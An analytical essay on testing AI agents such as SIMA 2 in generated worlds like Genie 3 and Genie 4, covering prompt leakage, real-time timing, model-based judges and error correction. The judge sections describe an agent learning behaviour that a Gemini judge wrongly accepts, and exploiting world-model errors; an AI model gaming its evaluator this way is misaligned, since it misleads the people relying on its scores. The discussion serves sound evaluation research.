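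Genie 3's stated limits also affect which tasks a tester can set. Besides the narrow range of actions, it has trouble with several independent agents in one world, it cannot reproduce real places exactly, and it often produces legible text only when the words are in the prompt. A sign on the cabin saying which door to use would not help the agent if the text were illegible. Genie 4's developers list most of the same weaknesses and add that several complicated text edits can make objects drift, so an experimenter who keeps adding things to make a task harder may damage the rest of the scene.

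Until recently, few people outside Google could examine this. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). A day later, it began offering developers 720p worlds with real-time controls (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). In principle, outside researchers can now connect their own agents to the model.

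### Keeping the goal out of the world

Parker-Holder and Fruchter connected a SIMA agent to Genie 3, gave the agent a goal in each world, and let it send navigation actions. They write that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal". The goal is in the agent's history $h_t$ but not in the world model's prompt $c$.

A fair test requires keeping the agent's task out of the world model's prompt. World models learn from videos, and in videos people who set out to open a door usually open it. If the prompt included "the explorer opens the blue door", the most probable next frames would show an open door, perhaps even if the agent had pressed the wrong key or was standing a metre to the left. The agent would then get credit for something the prompt caused.

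A world model isn't perfectly neutral even when it isn't given the agent's instruction, because its other inputs can contain clues to the goal. A tester who wants the agent to find a red mushroom will probably ask for a landscape with a red mushroom in it. The agent's behaviour is also a clue, since a door is more likely to open after twenty frames of steady walking towards it than after twenty frames of wandering. An agent could therefore walk steadily up to a door, press a key that shouldn't open it, and still see it open. The statement about Genie 3 concerns its inputs and doesn't rule this out.

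Genie 4 can weaken the separation, because other models help direct its worlds. Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating media, anchors how things look and behave, and other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep the simulation coherent. Gangwar describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash divides the main goal of a user's prompt into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. This is a problem when the goal in the prompt is also the agent's task, but it is harmless when the prompt asks for a storm that floods the path, because the storm is part of the setting and every agent has to cope with it.

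In Google DeepMind's robotics experiments, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. In one demonstration, a simulated humanoid robot plays checkers. The captions describe the robot's next action, and Genie 4 draws the robot doing it. This can show that Argon plans sensibly and that Genie 4 follows captions, but it is not evidence that any agent can control a robot's hand, because the world model generated the movements.

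雷峰网 argues that this set-up could be self-confirming. A caption that specifies a successful grasp may make the model more likely to generate one, and Gemini then judges from the generated frames whether the grasp succeeded. The size of this effect is unknown, because no one has published a measurement of it and Google DeepMind has not disclosed how the captions enter the network. It is very unlikely to be zero, since captions are meant to direct what happens in the generated frames.

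The commentary also suggests checking whether the result depends on the action by starting twice from the same scene and changing only the action. In its example, a robot arm dispenses liquid into a small well, once with good aim and once clearly off to the side. If both attempts produce the same full well, the result doesn't depend on the aim, and an agent that practised there would never learn to aim. To isolate the effect of the caption in the same way, a tester could replay one fixed series of key presses many times, half the time with a caption that mentions the blue door opening and half without. Since the keys are identical, any difference in how often the door opens comes from the text. Many replays are needed because each one starts from different noise.

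A program that checks moves against the rules of checkers could catch an illegal move without relying on Gemini's judgement. It would still need the positions of the pieces, and if it read them from the generated frames, any mistake in the frames could make its check wrong. The simpler precaution is to limit the steering text to the setting, fix it before the run, and use the same text for every agent being compared. SIMA 2 would then receive the instruction to open the blue door, and Genie 4 would receive only a description of a forest path with two cabins.

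## Does the world wait for the agent?

A world model generates a frame only when a program sends it an action. The program can therefore pause the world until the agent has chosen an action, or it can request frames at a steady rate whether or not the agent is ready. The agent and the world model are the same either way, but the task is harder, sometimes much harder, when the world doesn't pause.

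### Two versions of the loop

In *lockstep*, each side waits for the other:

```
frame = world.reset()
until the run ends:
    action = agent.decide(frame)     (the world waits)
    frame = world.step(action)       (the agent waits)
```

In *real time*, frames continue at a fixed rate:

```
frame = world.reset()
agent starts deciding from frame
24 times a second, until the run ends:
    if a decision is ready:
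        action = the decision
        agent starts deciding from the latest frame
    otherwise:
        action = a substitute
    frame = world.step(action)
```

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes both loops in nearly this form, for agents that play Frogger and Snake. The substitute is a null action, so the game moves on without input. If the interval between frames is long enough that the agent always finishes, the real-time loop becomes lockstep.

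A world model does nothing between requests, so it is easy to run in lockstep with the agent. An ordinary game keeps running unless someone stops it, so *VideoGameBench* (2025), a benchmark of popular video games, has a "Lite" version that pauses the game while the agent decides what to do.

### What a quarter of a second costs

At 24 frames a second, each frame lasts 41.7 milliseconds. Suppose an agent takes 250 milliseconds to make each decision and is walking towards the red mushroom at 1.5 metres a second. While it decides, six frames appear and it walks 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 metres.

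If the world waits, the walker is still where the frame showed it when the decision takes effect, but the test takes longer. Ten seconds of walking take 240 frames, and an agent that makes one decision per frame needs a minute to get through them.

If the world continues and the last key stays held, an agent that decides to stop at the mushroom walks 0.375 metres too far, and an agent turning at 90 degrees a second turns 22.5 degrees too far. Mouse movements need to be handled separately, because if the program repeated the whole of the last action, it would apply a 10-degree mouse movement six times before the next decision and swing the view by 60 degrees.

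If the program releases the keys after one frame instead, the walker moves in only one frame out of six. It hardly overshoots, but its average speed falls to 0.25 metres a second.

None of these substitutes makes the agent's information newer. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a control system for robots, states the limit formally. If computing takes time $\delta$, the action at time $t$ cannot depend on anything observed after $t-\delta$. The delay can be longer than the computing time, because a finished decision may have to wait for the next frame. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the time from observation to effect the "action age". An agent that needs 260 milliseconds has an action age of seven frames, or 292 milliseconds.

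An agent can compensate by releasing W early. To do so it has to know its own delay, which no single frame shows.

### Several actions per decision

In this example, a chunk of six actions exactly fills the gap. While the walker carries out one chunk, the agent computes the next, so every frame has an action that the agent chose. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) lists this overlap among the established ways of avoiding stalls in robot control.

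The cost is that the later actions in a chunk rest on older information. For a chunk that starts at frame $t$, the agent chose all six actions from the history as it stood six frames earlier:

$$a_{t+j} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_{t-6}), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 5.$$

The first action is therefore based on a frame 250 milliseconds old and the last on one 458 milliseconds old. In lockstep, the first action would be based on the current frame, but the agent would still choose the sixth without seeing the five frames before it. In the real-time version, if a deer steps into the path just after the agent receives a frame, the agent cannot press a key in response for almost half a second.

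*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example of a robot whose policy predicts 12 actions at a time and takes four steps to compute them. The policy starts from the observation at step 5 and predicts actions 5 to 16, while the robot carries out actions 5 to 8 from the previous chunk. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first four actions, because those steps have passed, and carries out actions 9 to 16. At step 16, the robot is therefore acting on an observation that is 11 steps old.

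In a generated environment, acting in chunks also means that the agent discovers the world model's errors later. If the model fails to apply the first press of W and the chunk goes on to turn left, the agent turns in the wrong place and can't correct this until a later chunk.

Whether the world waits for the agent matters more in some games than in others. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 120 browser games, giving them only screenshots. The models could send a fixed sequence of key presses or write a short program that checked the screen about every 0.4 seconds and reacted without another call to the model. In games where an idle player soon loses, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs with both options and 50.8 per cent with fixed sequences alone. Across all the games, the difference was about four percentage points, because many of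 them don't need quick reactions.

### A fast model and a slow one

SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite over the more capable Gemini Pro to reduce the delay. The main text of their report says that SIMA 2 issues its actions in chunks, but doesn't say how long a chunk is or how long a decision takes.

For harder tasks, SIMA 2 can take instructions from the slower Gemini Pro, which SIMA Team ran only once every $k$ steps. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram. If the world keeps running, Pro's instructions have to remain valid for a while. For example, "go to the red mushroom" is still useful two seconds late, but "turn left now" may not be.

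*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in Doom. A background process sets a course of action, such as turning right until the agent is aiming at the rightmost enemy, and a faster routine chooses the action for each frame. This agent reacted much faster than one that alternated between reasoning and acting with the same model, and it kept the benefit of reasoning.

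### The same agent with and without a pause

Several experiments from 2026 ran the same agents on the same tasks with the world paused and with it running. The largest drop in score when the world was running was in *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), which used 100 small games that agents saw through screenshots and played with mouse and keys. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, solved 75 per cent of the games when they paused for each decision, but 9 per cent at normal speed. When the games ran 4, 16 and 64 times slower, it solved 17, 48 and 57 per cent. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high added 17 percentage points with the games paused, but only one at normal speed.

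These games were designed to penalise delay, so 9 per cent is not typical of games in general. They are also hard for people. One of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, solved nine of 20 chosen at random.

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol on several kinds of game through VISTA, an older program that allows one action per call to the model. The median call took about six seconds. In games where an idle player soon loses, success fell from 56.7 per cent paused to 16.7 per cent live. In games that change only when the player acts, it did not fall (55.8 per cent paused, 60.8 per cent live). Since the model and the software were the same in both kinds of game, this is strong evidence that the loss comes from the game continuing while the model chooses its action.

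A live score also depends on the speed of the hardware that runs the agent. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the agent's own behaviour by adding a third clock, which advances one second for every 64 tokens the model writes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70 per cent of the benchmark's 50 games and web tasks with the world paused, 30 per cent on the token clock and 14 per cent live. The drop from 70 to 30 per cent doesn't depend on hardware speed, so it shows that Claude Opus 5 wrote too much before acting.

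Pausing the simulator can also reverse how methods rank. *RTNav* (Lee, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested six existing methods for finding a named object in simulated indoor scenes. BeliefMapNav was the best when the simulator waited and the worst when it ran at 30 steps a second. VLFM, a faster method, performed almost as well without the wait. These methods receive distances and positions as well as images, so their task is easier than SIMA 2's, but delay has the same effect.

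| Experiment | Agent | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck, 100 small games | GPT-6 Astra | 75.0% | 9.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, 50 games and web tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, same tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 120 browser games | GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, same games | GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |
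| Lee and colleagues, object search | BeliefMapNav | 65.5% | 27.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, same task | VLFM | 52.6% | 51.3% |

A lockstep score measures whether the agent can choose a good action from what it has seen, however long that takes. A real-time score also depends on whether it chooses soon enough, which includes judging how long to think and where things will be when the key takes effect. No standard correction would make the two scores comparable, because the drop in the table ranges from about one point to 66. If SIMA 2 scored 60 per cent in lockstep and another agent scored 50 per cent in real time, a tester would not know which agent was better in either setting.

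Pan and colleagues found the same reversal with agents that read text descriptions of six kinds of game. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. But speed alone was not enough to score well, as even the best of the fast models averaged under 17.

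Training in a world that waits for the agent does not teach it to act in time. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that waited for it, and under the heaviest time pressure it lost at least 97 per cent of its reward. Its reward in Snake was 0.02 under that pressure, compared with 0.85 for a model trained in real time, with the pressure rising gradually and new observations arriving as it reasoned. An agent trained in a generated world that waits for it may therefore do badly when it plays a game or controls a robot in real time.

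All these experiments used hand-written games and simulators. In a generated environment, delay also uses up the limited time the world lasts. Genie 3 supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction. In each minute of real time, an agent that needs 250 milliseconds per decision can make 240 decisions, while one that needs six seconds can make ten. The frames that pass while the agent decides also add to the drift, so even a stationary object, such as a mushroom, may change shape or disappear before a slow agent reaches it.

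### People under a time limit

A time limit can distort the human scores as well. SIMA Team gave experienced players the same limits as the agents, and also recorded their results without the limits. Many players struggled to finish in time, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. SIMA Team attributes their trouble to inattention at the start, equipment delays and the difficulty of precise control.

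Three seconds is very little time for a person. People playing the games that Tang and colleagues used acted every 0.87 seconds on average, so they would have time for about three actions. An agent that needs 250 milliseconds per decision could make 12. In combat tasks, SIMA Team's players did substantially better without the time limit.

SIMA 2 comes close to human performance in many of its training games, but the size of the gap depends on which human score you compare it with. The score with limits is the fairer comparison because the agent had the same limits, though it partly reflects inattention and slow equipment. In the two games that were new to both people and agents, people more often ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored badly, so similar success rates there can reflect quite different abilities.

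### Timing in the published Genie runs

Genie 2 appears to have run in lockstep with the agent, although its developers do not use the word. Parker-Holder and colleagues write that the agent provides an action at each step and the model then simulates the next observation. Their examples, including those in which a SIMA agent is told to open the red and blue doors, came from the full model, which was too slow to run in real time. Engadget also reports that Genie 2 took a few moments to generate the next frame. The agent therefore almost certainly did not have to rush to keep up.

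Timing and picture quality can change together, because a slow model that produces better pictures is usable in lockstep but not in real time. If an agent did worse in the distilled Genie 2 than in the full one, the cause could be the faster pace or the poorer images.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 responds to new inputs several times a second. They do not say whether it kept generating frames while the SIMA agent was deciding, and neither does SIMA Team in the main text of its report. Genie 3 seems more likely to have kept running, because SIMA Team built the agent for speed and writes that the agent "periodically" receives the latest frame. But that description covers all the agent's environments, and Genie 3 could have waited for the agent.

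Until the developers say whether Genie 3 waited for SIMA 2 to choose each key, the agent's successes there are evidence that it can choose keys that lead to a mushroom, but not that it can do so while the world keeps moving. This uncertainty matters less for the agent's improvement after practice in Genie 3, provided that the timing was the same before and after.

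## What have agents done in generated worlds, and who judged it?

Google DeepMind has published four sets of results for SIMA agents in Genie worlds. Two are sets of demonstration videos, one made with Genie 2 and the other with Genie 3. The other two are studies of SIMA 2 in Genie 3. Only one of the four produced scores. A Gemini model assigned them, and the agent it judged also has a Gemini model at its core.

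### Demonstrations in Genie 2 and Genie 3

Parker-Holder and colleagues gave a SIMA agent tasks in two scenes that Genie 2 generated from single images. One was the forest path with the red and blue doors. The other showed a knight in a cave facing three archways, with glowing plants behind the left, darkness behind the middle and stairs behind the right. In separate runs, the agent was told "Go up the stairs", "Go where the plants are" and "Go to the middle door". The developers present the videos as examples of the agent following instructions in environments it had never seen.

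Every run in the cave starts from the same picture, so the agent can't work out its task from the scene alone, as it could with a lone mushroom in a clearing. The text describing the cave went to Imagen 3, which generated that picture. Genie 2 received only the picture, so instructions about where the knight should go couldn't influence the frames.

The developers don't say how many attempts each video took. An agent that walked through a random archway would be right one time in three, so a researcher who kept only the successful runs would need about three attempts per video. The three videos therefore don't show how often this agent takes the right archway, though they do rule out an agent that always takes the same one.

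For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter used a more recent SIMA agent and gave it several goals in each world. Visitors to their page can pick a world and a goal and watch the agent achieve it. The stated purpose was to check that Genie 3's worlds were compatible with future agent training, and the videos meet that modest aim. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the runs as tests of SIMA and repeated the developers' hope that such worlds would help researchers "explore their weaknesses". The page can't show the agent's weaknesses because it includes only goals the agent achieved.

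### SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds

SIMA 2 learned to act only in video games and research environments, none of them photorealistic. The SIMA Team therefore tested it in photorealistic city and nature scenes generated by Genie 3, and reports that it could navigate to particular points of interest across a wide range of them. The team calls this a proof of concept that training in simulated 3D environments carries over to more realistic ones, and perhaps eventually to robots.

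This study was qualitative and reported no success rate. It is good evidence that SIMA 2 can find its way in a photorealistic world at least some of the time, which was not obvious beforehand, but an agent that fails half its tasks could produce the same evidence. SIMA Team says the agent did well "particularly at navigation-based tasks". Genie 3 supports few other actions, so weaker results on other tasks could come from the world as easily as from the agent.

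SIMA Team also tested the agent qualitatively in the adventure game The Gunk. A person gave SIMA 2 one instruction after another, and it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, as far as a checkpoint called "Campsite". This isn't a success rate either, and the person's choice of instructions helped. But The Gunk, unlike Genie 3, has checkpoints and determines when a player has reached one, so nobody had to judge whether the agent got there.

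In the other study, SIMA 2 practised in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA Team used urban worlds for training and natural ones for testing. The tasks were mostly navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or, in the test worlds, going to a red mushroom. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks, a Gemini model scored each recording from 0 to 100, and SIMA Team trained the agent on the scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural worlds, the trained agent outscored the original on most tasks.

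These are points on the judge's scale, which rewards direct behaviour as well as completion, so a gain of 25 points doesn't mean 25 more successes in every 100 attempts. An agent that used to wander to the lollipop and now walks straight to it would gain points without succeeding more often.

Improvement on "most tasks" is also weaker evidence than it may seem if there are few tasks. For example, if training had no effect, seven or more of ten test tasks would still improve by luck about 17 per cent of the time. The near-universal gains on the urban tasks are much harder to attribute to luck, but the agent trained on those tasks.

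If the improvement in the natural worlds is real, one possible explanation is that SIMA 2 became better at finding things in realistic scenery. Another is that it learned how Genie 3 responds to its controls, such as how far the view turns for a given mouse movement. This would help in a wood as much as in a street because Genie 3 generates both. SIMA Team describes the test worlds as entirely different types of environment. The scenery is entirely different, but a test of how far the skill extends would also need a world from a different generator.

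Hadsell and colleagues report no agent scores on the Genie 4 page. They mention SIMA only under future applications, as an example of an agent that could learn new skills in such worlds.

### Measured results in unfamiliar games

SIMA Team did measure success rates in two conventional games that SIMA 2 had never practised, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game that has been on sale only since June 2024, in an unfinished version, so Gemini is unlikely to have learned much about it from the internet. Gemini's training data is, by contrast, full of Minecraft. For Minecraft, SIMA Team used 50 tasks from a set of tests called MineDojo and ran each from 15 starting configurations.

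SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of SIMA 2 shows both agents trying to find a campfire there, and only SIMA 2 succeeds. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds, including mining coal and fighting zombies and skeletons, though this count doesn't show how reliably it did each one.

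For comparison, SIMA Team also tested people who had played other video games but were new to ASKA and MineDojo. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 32 per cent of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19 per cent on 16 MineDojo tasks. SIMA Team concludes that the agent's first performance in a new game is approaching a person's.

The low human scores show that the tasks are hard for a newcomer, but they are less useful for measuring how close the agent is to a person. People attempted only some of the agents' tasks, and with 16 tasks, the average moves by six points if everybody passes a single task instead of failing it. SIMA Team warns against reading much into the comparison, because people and agents failed for different reasons. First-attempt scores also don't show how quickly people and agents learn. People learned these games so fast that only their first attempts counted, whereas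 SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of training to improve in ASKA.

Even so, these results are better supported than any from Genie 3, because the set of tasks is known, SIMA Team wrote the success criteria in advance, and a program applied those criteria without any need for judgment.

### Four ways to decide whether a task is done

In MineDojo and the research environments, the scoring program reads the stored state. If the instruction is "Lift the cube", the program compares the cube's position before and after. This is the most reliable method because the state determines whether the cube has moved.

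Testers can rarely access the state of a commercial game, so in ASKA and seven other games SIMA Team judged the agent by what appears on the screen. Many games display a message when a player collects wood or opens a menu. A program reads the message with optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text. Other checks use the colours of certain pixels or the keys the agent pressed.

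An agent could trigger such a message by accident while clicking through menus. SIMA Team therefore made many of the tests stricter than the SIMA 1 versions. On tasks where this makes sense, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so the agent has to stop once it has reached the goal. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent can take after completing them. Others give the agent several instructions in sequence, each only after it has completed the one before, and it has to complete them all. SIMA 1 scores lower on these tests than on the originals.

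Where no program could decide, people watched a video of the run. SIMA Team collected five independent ratings of each video because raters sometimes disagree. Suppose that each rater is right 90 per cent of the time and that the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{5-k} \approx 0.991.$$

Five people therefore make about one mistake in 110 videos, compared with 11 for one person. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake, for example because the camera angle makes the character seem to have reached the mushroom when it is still two metres away.

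The fourth method replaces the people with a vision-language model, which processes images and text. The model receives the video and the instruction and returns a verdict. It is much cheaper than five people and can score any task someone can describe in words, so researchers can use it on the thousands of attempts that training requires.

A generated environment such as Genie 3 has no stored state for a scoring program to read. A hybrid such as Po and colleagues' Doom model is a partial exception. A program could read the player's position from the model's map, but the map contains only walls, so the program could not use it to locate an object such as a mushroom.

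On-screen text is little better. A photorealistic wood displays no messages, so a tester would have to ask for them in the prompt, much as one Genie 4 demonstration used a prompt to add arrows, route markers and coin-like targets to a ski run. In a game, the message "Mushroom collected" appears because the stored state has changed, whereas in a generated world it would appear because the model has learned that such messages tend to follow similar frames. The message would be part of the picture that the tester is trying to check.

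The record of the agent's actions is still reliable, because the actions come from the agent and not from the world model. A program can still check whether SIMA 2 stopped pressing keys after it arrived. This check doesn't show that the agent arrived at the right place, but it would catch one that happens to pass the mushroom and keeps walking.

People or models have to judge everything else. SIMA Team reports human ratings for six of its training games but none for the Genie 3 runs.

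### How the Gemini judge works

The Gemini judge scores a recording against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it acted, and unnecessary actions lower the score. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

SIMA Team wrote the rubric using a small set of recordings that people had compared in pairs, picking the better attempt at the task in each pair. The team adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge's scores agreed with these preferences.

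A judge can rank attempts correctly in comparisons of this kind and still draw the line between success and failure in the wrong place. Suppose a judge gives 70 to an attempt that reaches the mushroom and 40 to one that stops short. Adding 20 points to both scores wouldn't change its agreement with the human preference, but the failed attempt would now score 60 and count as a success. Checking the threshold requires people's verdicts on whether individual attempts succeeded. SIMA Team also collected such verdicts, but reports no figure for how often the Gemini judge agrees with them.

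The human judgements that SIMA Team describes were also based on recordings from games. Genie 3 produces things that games don't, such as an object that slowly changes shape or a door that opens for no clear reason. A rubric tuned on games doesn't settle whether an agent has succeeded if the mushroom it was heading for turned into a flower before it arrived.

Some evidence suggests that the judge is good enough for an agent to learn from. SIMA Team first used it in ASKA, on a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter and putting out the campfire. By the judge's scores, SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

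That last result is ambiguous on its own. The agent may have become more efficient than experienced players, who have no reason to avoid a detour, or it may have learned what the judge scores highly. But SIMA Team also trained a version on tasks set by another Gemini model, then tested it with a person telling it what to do next. Within an hour, it had advanced far enough through ASKA's sequence of inventions to build a shelter, much further than the original SIMA 2. The shelter exists in the game's state however Gemini scores it, so the judge's scores must have carried real information about success in that game. SIMA Team describes no comparable check for Genie 3.

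### What the judge's mistakes do to a score

A judge can reject a real success or accept a failure. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts (its detection rate), and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts (its false acceptance rate). The measured success rate is then

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

A fairly good judge might detect 90 per cent of successes and wrongly accept 15 per cent of failures (these figures are invented). If the agent truly succeeds in 30 per cent of its runs, the measured success rate is $0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.375$, or 37.5 per cent. If it truly succeeds in 5 per cent, the measured rate is $0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.15 = 0.1875$, or 18.75 per cent, which is almost four times the true rate.

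| True success | Measured success | Accepted runs that are real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | 18.75% | 24% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 72% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 98% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but it overstates the success rates of weak agents, because they fail often and give it more failures to accept by mistake. It slightly understates the success rates of strong agents. At a true success rate of 60 per cent, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The right-hand column matters when an agent learns from its own accepted attempts. At a true success rate of 5 per cent, about three in four of those attempts are failures.

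If $s$ and $f$ are known, one can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

For the measured 18.75 per cent, this gives $(0.1875 - 0.15)/(0.90 - 0.15) = 0.05$, as it should. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction works only if the judge accepts successes more often than failures and the values of $s$ and $f$ are accurate. A tester estimates these values by having people label a sample of recordings and comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. If the sample contains 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge then scores 100 new runs, the corrected estimate for the agent with a true rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The tester couldn't distinguish this agent from one that never succeeds. Most of the uncertainty comes from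 the small number of runs and the estimate of $f$, so labelling more failures would reduce it, but labelling more successes would have little effect.

It is harder to be sure that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the runs being scored. Rates measured on recordings from Minecraft, where the stored state already contains the right answer, may not hold in Genie 3. They may also differ between tasks, since a judge can probably tell more easily whether an agent went up the stairs than whether it stopped next to a small mushroom.

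Training can also change the judge's error rates, which matters for SIMA 2's gains in Genie 3. If the rates stay constant, the judge's mistakes make improvement look smaller than it is. In the table, a true rise of 25 points, from 5 to 30 per cent, is measured as less than 19 points. But the agent may learn behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts, such as walking up to anything red and standing still in front of it. Suppose the agent's true success rate stays at 30 per cent, but its failures become more convincing, so the judge accepts 50 per cent of them instead of 15. Measured success then rises from 37.5 to 62 per cent with no real improvement.

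It takes a large change in the judge's behaviour to produce a false gain of that size, from one failure in seven accepted to one in two. This could well happen on a few tasks with look-alike objects. It is a less plausible explanation for gains on nearly every task, especially as training with the same kind of judge produced real progress in ASKA. SIMA 2 very probably did get better at its urban tasks, then, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. (An agent may also learn to take advantage of mistakes in the world model itself, which even a perfect judge might not notice.)

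### One model family in several roles

In SIMA Team's full training method, one Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2, which is built on another Gemini model, attempts them, and a third scores the result. All three learned from similar data, so they may misinterpret the same things in the same way.

Suppose SIMA 2 walks to a red flower in 10 per cent of its runs because it mistakes the flower for the red mushroom. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the agent's and the judge accepted 15 per cent of these runs, 1.5 per cent of all runs would be false successes of this kind. If the judge mistook the flower for a mushroom whenever the agent did, the figure would be 10 per cent. Asking the judge five times would not help much, because it would probably make the same mistake each time.

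Such a judge would still catch other failures, such as an agent that runs out of time in the middle of a field. Its false acceptance rate would therefore depend on why an agent fails, so two agents with the same true success rate could get different scores. A Gemini judge may accept failed attempts more often from an agent based on Gemini than from another company's agent, because it misreads the same things as the Gemini agent. Correcting both scores with the same $s$ and $f$ would not remove that bias.

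The task setter can add to the problem. SIMA Team prompts it to propose tasks that the agent can probably achieve from where it is standing. If the setter mislabels a water barrel as a rain collector, it may set the task of going to the rain collector. When the agent goes to the barrel and the judge marks the task as a success, the agent gets a perfect score for learning the wrong name. SIMA Team mentions a set of tasks in the Genie 3 study but doesn't say whether people or Gemini wrote them, so this may not have happened there. With Genie 4, Gemini models would also have a part in the world itself.

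People calibrated the judge, which makes gross errors unlikely. If Gemini regularly mistook flowers for mushrooms, its scores would disagree with human preferences, and SIMA Team would have adjusted the prompt. But the calibration set was small, and it could reveal this mistake only if the recordings contained it. Changing the prompt can also correct what Gemini pays attention to more easily than what it can see, so a better rubric won't help if Gemini can't tell the mushroom from the flower.

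Having people judge the Genie 3 recordings directly would largely settle the matter. People make mistakes too, but they have little reason to make the same ones as Gemini. A few hundred recordings from the natural worlds would be enough for a useful estimate, half from before training and half from after. The raters should not know which are which. They would also need to be able to say they can't decide, because in some recordings the mushroom may have changed before the agent reached it.

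## Is a failure the agent's or the world's?

Suppose a tester sends an agent to the blue door in the forest scene, and a minute later the agent is standing among the trees. The agent may have steered badly. The world model may have kept turning the view after the agent stopped moving the mouse. Or the agent may have looked away for half a minute and turned back to a cabin that no longer had a blue door. All three would be recorded as the same failed rollout.

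A success rate mixes these causes together. Let $w$ be the share of rollouts in which the world works properly, $c$ the agent's success rate in those rollouts, and $g$ its success rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$S = w\,c + (1-w)\,g.$$

Suppose the world works in 90 per cent of rollouts and the agent succeeds in half of those. If every rollout in a broken world fails, the agent scores 45 per cent. Under the same assumption, an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of the rollouts where the world works also scores 45 per cent if the world works only half the time. An agent that succeeds in half of the working rollouts, in a world that works half the time, gets the same score if 40 per cent of the broken rollouts happen to count as successes. More rollouts would make the score more precise, but the tester would still need separate evidence about the world to tell these cases apart.

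### How well worlds respond to keys

Benchmarks for world models supply some of this evidence, because they test the model without an agent, so bad steering can't explain a bad result. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve world models the same opening pictures and the same prepared sequences of key presses, lasting 10 to 60 seconds, in 1,006 test cases. Software estimates the camera's movement from the generated video and infers which keys would produce it. "Strict accuracy" is the share of frames in which the inferred keys exactly match the prepared ones.

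These are some of the scores in first-person view, all out of 100:

| Model | Overall | Strict accuracy | Memory, runs up to 15 s | Memory, runs over 30 s | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Lyra 2.0 (NVIDIA) | 69.6 | 90.9 | 73.7 | 53.9 | 4.8 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 68.5 | 85.9 | 67.1 | 41.3 | 45.5 |
| LingBot-World (Ant Group) | 58.8 | 91.2 | 57.8 | 26.3 | 3.8 |

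Genie 3 came first overall among the twelve models compared, which did not include Genie 4, but its frames matched the keys exactly only 62 per cent of the time, one of the lowest figures. It gets 78 per cent on a more lenient count, which accepts a frame if part of the movement is right, such as a step forward with an unwanted turn. The shape of its whole path scores 88.8. Xu, Sui and colleagues explain that a path can score well despite missed keys because a late response and a later overcorrection may cancel out.

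A mismatch between the key pressed and the character's movement is tolerable when the agent is walking to a door in plain view, because the agent can correct its course from the next frame. It matters more when the agent issues long action chunks or the task requires stopping at an exact spot. Some mismatches are not the model's errors. If the agent holds W and the character reaches a wall, the character should stop even though the key is still pressed. The benchmark therefore measures action following in open spaces.

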